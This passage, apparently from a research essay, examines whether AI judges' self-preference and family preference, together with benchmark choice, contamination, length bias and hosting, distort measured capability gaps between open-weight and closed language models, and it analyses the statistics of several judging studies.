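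This suggests that the grader's lineage matters little for most models in reference-based grading. The evidence is limited, because the same release also updated a test of customer-service agents, and the announcement doesn't give separate averages for open-weight and closed models. The release also didn't change the judges on any rubric or pairwise test. The first and second views predict a distortion on those tests, and this evidence for the fourth view doesn't rule it out.

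### Larger distortions from other sources

The choice of benchmarks affects the lag much more than the choice of judge. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, whereas a developer can leave out tests on which its model does badly. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding when it announced the model, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on CAISI's PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

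Some of this difference may be contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. CAISI's results on its two software benchmarks, both scored by automated tests, are consistent with that. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI has never published. But the tasks also differ, and rewriting a whole program may be harder for DeepSeek than repairing one.

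The gap in weighted scores depends on the mix of domains. CAISI's 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek would fall to about 17 points without the abstract puzzles and rise to 24.5 without maths. With only the public benchmarks, which exclude PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it would be 13.4. Part of the apparent improvement between CAISI's two reports, from a lag of eight months for DeepSeek to about six for GLM-5.2, may therefore come from the removal of the puzzles. Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the size of the gap can still differ a lot from one benchmark to another.

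The difference between public and private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis is about four months, and its authors suspect that developers of open-weight models filter out test questions less carefully or train more directly for the tests. Epoch AI likewise notes some evidence that open-weight models are more heavily optimised for benchmarks, in which case its own estimate of the gap would be too small. However, several other things could make the private gap too large:

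- OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems.
- Closed models receive the ARC puzzles through their own developers' services, which creates some risk that the questions leak to those developers.
- Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck.
- All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, where the lag is longest, are private, so subject and secrecy are hard to separate.

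Hosting can also widen the gap. Many testers pay an outside company to run open-weight models, particularly when they want a guarantee that nobody will store their private questions. Bugs or shortcuts at the host can make the model slightly worse than the version its developer released. The 17-benchmark study's analysts, who run WeirdML, say that they, Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR all use such hosts for private tests. They consider subtle faults hard to detect, and nobody has quantified the resulting error. CAISI avoids most of the problem by running the weights on its own servers. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai serves to users, and confirmed that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

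A model may also score below its real ability because the tester hasn't found the right way to prompt it. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai. The prompt asked for little more than an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. A loss of that size across DeepSeek V4 Pro's maths results would have added two to four weeks to its lag, several times the effect of an entirely spurious result on FrontierScience. CAISI also gives every model the same agent software and the same allowance of text, which is fair in one sense but may suit some models better than others.

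For the closed models in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI also switched off the developers' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. This measures what those models can do, but customers get versions that may refuse some of the same tasks. The gap between the open-weight and closed models available to the public is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the reported one, especially on cybersecurity tasks.

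Missing abilities can have a similar effect. Of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include an image, and Artificial Analysis gives text-only models just the words but still grades them on every question. If a model that can process images answers half of those 272 questions correctly and a text-only model answers none, this widens the gap between them by 1.4 points on the Intelligence Index. Those points reflect a real difference in ability, but they don't measure how well the text-only model reasons.

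## How large family preference is when answer quality is held fixed

On tests that use AI judges, the distortion depends on how much higher a judge scores its own family's answers than they deserve. This favour should be substantial if closed judges widen the gap, and small if judges mostly reward better answers. Measuring it requires holding answer quality fixed. Researchers have done this either by adjusting a judge's scores for human ratings of the same answers or by giving the same answers to judges from different families and comparing the verdicts.

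### Adjusting for human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, treat the score that a judge gives an answer as a sum of several parts:

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \epsilon.$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The terms have the following meanings:

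- $S$ is the average human rating of the answer, and $\beta_j$ is how closely judge $j$ follows human ratings.
- $\delta_j$ is the judge's leniency. A judge that gives everyone high marks has a high $\delta_j$ but need not be biased towards anyone.
- $\gamma_j$ is the judge's self-preference.
- $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is its family preference. This term doesn't apply to the judge's own answers, so the two kinds of favour stay separate.
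- $\alpha$ and $\eta_d$ set the general level of scores, overall and for each quality that the judge rates, such as helpfulness. $\epsilon$ is whatever remains unexplained.

Suppose $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another company's answer and 0.65 to its own company's.

The researchers fitted this statistical model to answers to 596 prompts, mostly general questions and texts to summarise. Nine models answered each prompt: three Claude models, two GPT models, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. Three trained human raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models then scored them with the same rubric.

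The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings warranted. The two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Only the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families. The coefficients are small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate self-preference at about 0.02, and most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. They point out that this could still matter when comparing models with scores as close as those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

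If only closed judges favour their relatives, the errors of different judges don't cancel. A GPT judge then widens the gap between a GPT model and a Llama model, a Llama judge doesn't change it, and averaging the two keeps half of the distortion. The family coefficient doesn't apply when a GPT judge compares Claude with Llama, because neither model is a relative. The judge might still favour Claude because Claude resembles GPT more than Llama does. The regression can't detect this, because it compares a judge's relatives with a single group of all unrelated models, both closed and open-weight.

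Noise in the human ratings could also produce part of the asymmetry. Agreement among the raters averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If that is the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.54, and nearly half of the variation in the human scores is noise. The regression would then remove only about half of any real difference in quality. A family whose answers were truly 0.04 better would seem to get a bonus of nearly 0.02 from a fair judge, and a family with worse answers would seem to get a penalty. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the stronger models and Llama 3 8B was among the weakest, so noise alone would push the results in the direction the researchers found.

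Spiliopoulou and colleagues argue that alpha is misleading when nearly all ratings are high, and report that all three raters agreed 81% of the time. They also repeated the analysis without the weakest models, and again with AI judges' ratings in place of the human ones. GPT and Claude judges still favoured their own families in both versions, so noise probably doesn't fully explain this preference.

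### Comparing judges on the same answers

Awuni and colleagues used the second approach, which needs no quality score for each answer. Their judges came from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, which the Chinese company 01.AI developed. The families make six pairs, and each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders on 194 prompts, which gives

$$194 \times 6 \times 2 \times 4 = 9{,}312$$

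judgments. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative. A family scored 1 if the judge picked its answer in both orders, and a half if the judge changed its mind when the order changed. The average of these scores is the judge's support for that family.

The obvious way to measure family preference is to take a judge's support for its own family and subtract its average support for the other three. But each comparison hands out exactly one point, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2. If $P$ is its support for its own family, the others average $(2-P)/3$, and the naive score is

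$$P - \frac{2-P}{3} = \frac{4P-2}{3}.$$

The naive score is a rescaled win rate, because its formula depends only on $P$. A family with better answers therefore gets a higher score even from a perfectly fair judge, which explains the score's 0.95 correlation with answer quality. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 0.620, which gives a naive score of 0.160, and the Yi judge's support for Yi was 0.497, which gives −0.004. These scores make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but a difference in answer quality could also produce the gap.

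Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers the same and change the judge. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers was 0.076 higher than the other three judges' average of 0.544. The Yi judge's support for Yi's answers was also 0.076 higher than the average from the other three judges, which was 0.421. The two judges were equally biased, but Qwen's better answers had raised its naive score by 0.084, while Yi's worse answers had lowered its score by 0.080.

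| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Naive score | Lift with the answers held fixed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points (interval 5.3 to 8.4). All four judges favoured models from their own family, so open-weight judges are not generally free of family preference. Llama's lift was the smallest, which is roughly consistent with *Play Favorites*, where Llama judges showed no family preference.

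Part of the 6.7 points comes from the other judges' own biases. When Qwen meets Yi, for example, the Yi judge favours Yi, which lowers the average that the Qwen judge is compared with. Suppose every judge gives its own family a bonus of $b$. A family then gains $b$ from its own judge and loses $b$ in a third of its comparisons under each of the others, so the measured lift is $4b/3$. A lift of 6.7 points therefore implies a bonus of about 5 points relative to a judge unrelated to either model. Replacing a judge from one model's family with one from the other's would move the win rate by about 10 points.

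The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Across 72 variants, the lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It was 3.9 points on prompts from WildBench, a collection of real users' requests, and 7.7 on prompts from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Without the Qwen judge, the lift fell to 3.7 points.

The judges also changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Splitting the point in these cases removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference. The lift among the consistent verdicts was 21.1 points. This isn't a better estimate, because those verdicts are a selected group and some judges contributed far more of them than others.

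### How much the human labels add

Awuni and colleagues also asked people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one of the three annotators, whose labels failed quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. The researchers could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, the family coefficient was 0.370 without the human labels in the analysis and 0.382 with them. In both cases, a judge's odds of preferring an answer were about 45% higher if a model from its own family had written it.

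Adjusting for quality is a weaker check than it seems. All four judges compared the same 248 pairs, and in this crossed design a judge was no more likely to be related to the better answer than to the worse one, so the adjustment had almost no chance of changing the coefficient. Like the medical study, the design also can't show whose verdicts are right. A better test would compare how often related and unrelated judges agree with people.

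*Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, had the same problem with closed judges. Two judges from different companies scored 400 answers from one to five, and each gave relatively higher scores to its own company's models. The difference between their scores shifted by 0.27 points in one direction on GPT's answers and by 0.18 in the other on Claude's. The researchers note that comparing two judges doesn't show which one is off.

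Awuni and colleagues' adjustment for predictability made much more difference, reducing the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining effect was statistically significant and corresponds to 12% higher odds that a judge prefers an answer from another model in its family.

The main limitation is that all the judges were open-weight models from 2024, so the study can't test whether closed judges are more biased. Most of the judging used compressed versions of the models, although a smaller run at higher precision gave nearly the same lift, 6.6 points. The human labels were noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs. The judges weren't very good either. Their combined verdicts matched the human ones on 57% of those 266 pairs, compared with 42% for always giving the most common label.

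### Newer judges

In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues measured an average self-preference of 1.22 places in a ranking of eight answers. Moving up one place means beating one more of seven rivals, so this bias raises the win rate by about 17 percentage points on average, and by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average is more than twice the family lift in the older open-weight panel. Some of the difference may come from the newer models or the medical questions, but a judge probably favours its own answers more than those of other models in its family.

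*Re-Search* (2026) measures family preference more recently. It uses three open-weight judges, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss-120b, to score models in a questioning game based on 200 research papers. Each judge rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two did. This preference didn't decide the ranking, as GPT-5.4 came first under all three judges and the Qwen judge ranked its own family last.

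In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise when they should not act, a GPT judge showed no family preference. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% when GPT-5.4 was the judge, 51.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% with the open-weight GLM-5. GPT-5.4 also agreed with the human majority on 97% of 277 answers, and when the right verdict is that clear, a judge has little opportunity to favour any model.

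### Rubrics

Rubrics should reduce favouritism because they replace a general impression with a series of yes-or-no questions. Pombal and colleagues tested this on two sets of tasks where a program could check each verdict. One set had 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas, and the other had 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The judges had to decide from the answer alone whether it met each requirement.

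Self-preference persisted. On the first set, 11 of the 12 judges were more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On the programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failed test when the code was its own.

That ratio makes the problem sound larger than it was, because GPT-5 failed very few tests. The published counts and ratios allow an estimate of how much GPT-5's mistakes raised each model's score:

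| Model | Tests failed | Share of failures that GPT-5 passed | Percentage points added to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 38% | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 578 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 853 | 6% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 953 | 2% | 0.3 |

GPT-5's actual lead over the open-weight Qwen model was 10.8 points. With GPT-5 as the judge, the lead would have been about 12.8 points. These figures leave out correct code that GPT-5 marked as wrong, which could change them somewhat.

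GPT-5 barely favoured its open-weight relative, gpt-oss-120b, over Claude Sonnet 4.5, an unrelated model of similar strength. Pombal and colleagues report a much higher family ratio for GPT-5, 11.9, but that figure seems to include GPT-5's own answers. The pairwise ratios imply about 3.7 for gpt-oss-120b alone. Even that probably overstates favouritism, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot than those of the weaker models in the comparison.

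Difficulty doesn't explain GPT-5's preference for its own code as easily. Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but in the easiest group it passed none of its own failed answers.

Self-preference also depends on the judging format. In a comparison limited to open-weight judges, it was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they used a rubric, and rubrics did about as well as a single overall score. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. A rubric therefore helps most when its criteria have definite answers, but such criteria can often be checked without a judge.

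### Reducing the bias within one judge

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to reduce self-preference by changing the judge's instructions. To measure it, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, on a scale from 0 to 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Their measure is

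$$\text{bias} = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}},$$

where $\rho$ is how often the model picks its own answer in both orders, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both.

The results varied widely between models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Of the models with a statistically significant bias, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured those of other models. The four largest positive biases all belonged to open-weight models, which is the opposite of the pattern in *Play Favorites*.

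These figures may reflect more than self-preference. The baseline uses only other models' answers, so it can't correct for a judge's taste for features that its own answers have or lack. If Claude prefers longer answers than it writes, for instance, it will seem biased against itself. GPT-5 and Gemini decided which answers were equally good, so a judge with different standards could also seem biased in either direction.

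To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four highly biased judges. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved by less than 20% on average. All four were open-weight, so it's unclear whether the method would work on the closed judges that researchers mostly use. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first didn't reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes made it slightly worse. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate but did not reduce their self-preference.

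Other methods adjust the scores or the judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bias from a set of human ratings and subtracting it from later scores, which works only while the new answers resemble the rated ones. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed, although that also changes what the test measures. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training both affect self-preference, so developers could in principle train judges to be fairer.

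### Which gaps the effect could reverse

A bonus of five percentage points can reverse a comparison only if the better model's true win rate is below 55%, equivalent to a lead of less than about 35 Elo points. Neighbours on a leaderboard are often closer than that. Awuni and colleagues note that their 6.7-point lift exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, where the median gap is 1.09 points. They offer this only as a comparison of scale, because the two figures measure different things. A judge's family preference would also raise the scores of only the models in its own family, so it would not affect every pair of neighbours.

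In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) test more directly how often judges get the order wrong. They ran 14 models from six developers as customer-service agents, in 25 configurations, and compared the judges' scores with mostly automatic checks of whether the agents had completed their tasks. Judges favoured agents from their own family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from those checks. Opus preferred the worse agent less than 1% of the time when two agents' success rates were far apart, but 31% of the time when the rates were within ten percentage points of each other. GPT-5.5 did so in 39% of these close comparisons. Family preference probably caused only some of these mistakes, since random error also reverses close comparisons.

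Self-preference can overturn much larger leads than the average family bonus can. The 17-point average in the medical study could reverse a true win rate of up to 67%, or a lead of about 120 Elo points. A closed model that judges its own answers could therefore move ahead of a clearly better open-weight model.

Family preference can still change the size of a gap even when it's too weak to reverse it. In LMArena's sample table, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek R1 by 50 Elo points. Adding five percentage points to R1's win rate against Gemini would shrink that lead to about 15 Elo points, and adding five to Gemini's would increase it to about 86.

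## Whether human raters and other judges report the same gap

The most direct way to test a judge is to have other raters rate the same answers. If human raters and judges from other model families all report about the same gap between open-weight and closed models, the judge's family can't matter much. It seemed to matter a great deal in the 2023 *QLoRA* tournament, where GPT-4's lead over the best open-weight model more than doubled when GPT-4 replaced human raters as the judge. Later comparisons tried more judges, and some also tested how much the gap depends on the length and style of the answers.

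### Other judges on AlpacaEval

For each of AlpacaEval's 805 everyday requests, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer and gives the probability that the model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the baseline answers, so if it overrates its own answers, every other model's win rate falls. That would exaggerate GPT-4 Turbo's lead but have little effect on the gap between, say, Claude and Qwen, because both would lose about the same amount.

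Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, kept GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline and tried two other judges. The win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's win rate | Mistral Large's | GPT-4's (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
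| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges put the models in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first, so Claude and Mistral each ranked it above themselves. Dubois and colleagues conclude that judges favour themselves, but that the effect is often smaller than the differences between models.

The size of the gaps varied much more between judges than the order of the models did. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Mistral Large corresponds to about 125 Elo points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 162 with Claude and only 31 with Mistral. Some of this variation is self-preference. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, Claude's lowered the other three models' win rates by about 6 percentage points on average but raised its own by 3. Mistral's verdicts raised the other three models' win rates by about 7 points and its own by 13. The increase across all models looks more like random error,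 which pulls all win rates towards 50%.

GPT-4 Turbo doesn't seem to have exaggerated its own lead much. If it had, Claude should have given GPT-4 Turbo's rivals higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it gave lower ones to every rival except itself. But all five models were closed at the time, so the table can't show how changing the judge affects an open-weight model's win rate.

### Other judges on Arena-Hard

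Arena-Hard includes many open-weight models. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, sorted 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each request on seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers then chose 500 requests by drawing two from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own answer before comparing the model's answer with a baseline from an older GPT-4. It compares each pair in both orders and gives one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

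The researchers compared different judges' rankings of 20 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Their agreement score gives a pair of models 1 if both rankings clearly place the same model higher, −1 if they clearly place different models higher, and 0 if either ranking doesn't clearly separate them.

| Judge | Agreement with human votes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 0.93 |
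| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 91.5% | 0.97 |

Llama, the only open-weight judge, came last, but Claude 3 Opus did barely better. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with either would have changed the ranking considerably and moved it further from the human ranking.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 Turbo favoured OpenAI's models. It ranked the five GPT models an average of 0.6 places higher than human voters did, and the four Claude models an average of one place lower. (The paper gives 0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divided by five models instead of four.) If both rankings cover the same 20 models without ties, the gains and losses must cancel out. The GPT models gained three places in total and the Claude models lost four, so the other 11 models, eight of them open-weight,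 together gained one. GPT-4 Turbo's favouritism therefore seems to have changed the order of the closed models while leaving the open-weight ones, on average, about where human voters put them. The gap in points could still have changed, because ranks don't show how far apart the models scored.

The second version of Arena-Hard has 750 requests and two judges. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's code uses GPT-4.1 by default, while the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. The baselines are OpenAI's o3-mini for hard requests and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing, so both judges and both baselines are closed. Lushtaku and colleagues also point out that companies update and retire closed judges. Once a company retires a judge, nobody can rerun an old comparison to check how much the result depended on that judge.

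### Correcting for length and style

Longer answers did well on the original AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

They corrected for this by modelling the judge's verdicts as

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \text{logistic}\left(\text{model} + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta \ell}{\sigma} + \text{request}\right).$$

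Here $\Delta \ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $\sigma$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. This changed the win rates of the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo to 41.9% and 51.6%, respectively.

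The correction generally helped closed models, which often wrote shorter answers. Open-weight models that developers had trained further on preference ratings lost the most. One of these, a Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel, wrote answers almost twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's. With the same judge, it went from 5.9 percentage points ahead of Claude before the correction to 10.4 points behind after it.

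The level gap between the best closed and open-weight models shrank only slightly after the correction, though, from 15.1 to 13.4 points. GPT-4 Turbo, the best closed model, has a win rate of 50% by definition. The best open-weight model was Snorkel's, at 34.9%, before the correction and Qwen1.5 72B, at 36.6%, afterwards. The length bias had mostly affected which open-weight model ranked first.

Arena-Hard applies a similar correction that also covers headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 by asking the model for more detail. After the correction, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7.

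Correcting for length can also remove real differences in quality, because a longer answer may contain more useful information and the regression doesn't separate useful detail from padding. Still, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that it removed more bias than real differences in quality.

### A worked example from 2026

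*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores from two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the same answers. The researchers gave AI agents 84 small neural networks whose inner workings were already known. For each network, an agent had to describe the network's task and explain what each relevant part does. The judges then compared the agents' descriptions with the correct ones.

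Three of the four models behind the agents were closed: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fourth was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, so the results don't measure the gap between the best models on each side. They do show how much a gap can change with the judge. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the table gives each closed model's lead over Qwen:

| Measure | Judge | GPT-5.4's lead | Claude's lead | Gemini's lead |
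|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Task accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Description quality | GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Description quality | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The results for task accuracy look like self-preference. GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen was 0.10 larger when GPT-5.4 was the judge, and Gemini's lead was slightly larger when Gemini was the judge. With 84 tasks, 0.10 is about eight verdicts. The GPT judge accepted about five more of GPT's answers than the Gemini judge did, and about three fewer of Qwen's.

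Description quality shows the opposite. GPT-5.4's lead over Qwen was 50% larger when its rival Gemini was the judge, and Gemini's own lead grew the least. Gemini was more lenient towards all three closed models, but not towards Qwen. One possible reason is that this measure allowed half marks for partly correct descriptions. A lenient judge raises the scores of models with many borderline answers, but has little effect on a model whose answers are mostly wrong. If that is the explanation, the gap widened because the judge was lenient, not because of which model family it belongs to.

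Khan and colleagues guard against favouritism by using the lower of the two judges' scores for each answer. This also narrows GPT-5.4's lead in task accuracy to 0.38, from the 0.43 that averaging the two scores would give. The judges disagreed about GPT's answers more often than about Qwen's, so taking the lower score reduced GPT's accuracy more.

Two people also rated the answers to 10 of the tasks without knowing which model had written each answer, and they mostly agreed with the combined AI scores. But with only 10 tasks, one verdict changes a model's task accuracy by 0.10, so the human ratings can't show which judge's gap is more accurate.

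### What agreement figures leave out

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested whether such figures are a good guide. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges built by nine developers. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as the CAPA measure of model similarity does, were only 0.38 to 0.51. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

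Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to chance agreement, but chance can't explain most of it. An MT-Bench comparison can be labeled a win for either answer or a tie. If these three labels are about equally common, as the researchers say, chance agreement is about one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, because the agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie and the kappa figures apparently include them. A kappa of 0.51 would then mean the best judge agreed with people in about 67% of all comparisons. Two human voters on MT-Bench agreed in 63% of cases when Zheng and colleagues counted ties, so the best judges are about as reliable as a second person.

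How a judge handles ties can greatly change the measured gap. Suppose a fifth of comparisons are ties, as on Chatbot Arena, and a judge agrees with every human vote for a winner but gives every tie to the closed model. Its agreement with humans would be 100% with ties excluded, yet it would raise the closed model's win rate by ten percentage points, counting a tie as half a win. The best open-weight and closed models are likely to tie more often than a random pair, because their answers are closer in quality.

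A judge's accuracy also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct labels. Three open-weight judges, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and gpt-oss-120b, had kappas between 0.69 and 0.72 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Norman and colleagues switched off reasoning for several judges, including GPT-5.4, so the order might change with reasoning on. Still, the result suggests that researchers can use a judge from an open-weight family without giving up accuracy.

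A consistent judge can also be biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time it ran, but it strongly favoured the answer in one of the two positions. The study doesn't measure whether judges favour models from their own family, so a judge could do well on all of the study's measures and still overrate those models.

Lushtaku and colleagues compared open-weight and closed judges on 2,000 human votes from LMArena. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash tied for the highest agreement with the voters, with a kappa of only 0.17. Individual votes are hard to predict even for people, as the researchers' own kappa with the original voters was about 0.2 when they labelled 200 requests themselves.

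Averaging over many votes removes much of this noise. With Gemma as the judge and a method that accounts for its confidence, the estimated Elo ratings were off by an average of 54 points per model. That is still slightly more than the 50 points by which Gemini 2.5 Pro led DeepSeek R1 in LMArena's sample table. Gemma also isn't a neutral judge for every comparison, since Google makes both Gemma and the closed Gemini models.

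### Human votes on Arena

Human votes don't depend on any AI judge's lineage, and in July 2026 they placed a model from an open-weight developer level with some of the best closed models. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Arena's voters preferred Moonshot's Kimi K3 to every leading American model, including the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). In the general text ranking, K3 tied with Sol and came ahead of the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8.

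Taken literally, the text ranking implies that K3 barely lags behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in the same month, CAISI's mostly automatic tests put another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, about six months behind the leading American models. These results don't directly conflict, because K3 may be a better model than GLM-5.2. K3 had been available for only hours when Axios reported its ranking, and Moonshot didn't plan to release the weights until 27 July. The July ranking is also too old to describe the current gap, because by mid-October Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) was listing newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

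Votes are likely to show a smaller gap than difficult automatic checks. Many requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, which leaves voters little besides style to judge. In front-end coding, voters can see whether a page looks good and seems to work, but may not notice faults that software tests would catch. CAISI's tests include hacking challenges and rewriting whole programs, where a strong model can succeed and a weaker one fail completely.

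Style affects human votes even when the answers differ in quality. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because they had found that people favoured longer answers too. In Li and colleagues' style correction, length had a larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. If open-weight models still write longer answers than closed ones, as they often did on AlpacaEval in 2024, uncorrected votes will understate the gap. A judge that matches human votes perfectly would then understate it by the same amount.

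Some of Arena's newer scores also involve an AI judge. Since October, Arena has used one in Agent Arena, its leaderboard for AI agents, to decide whether a failed command was the agent's mistake.

### Private tests and unequal sampling

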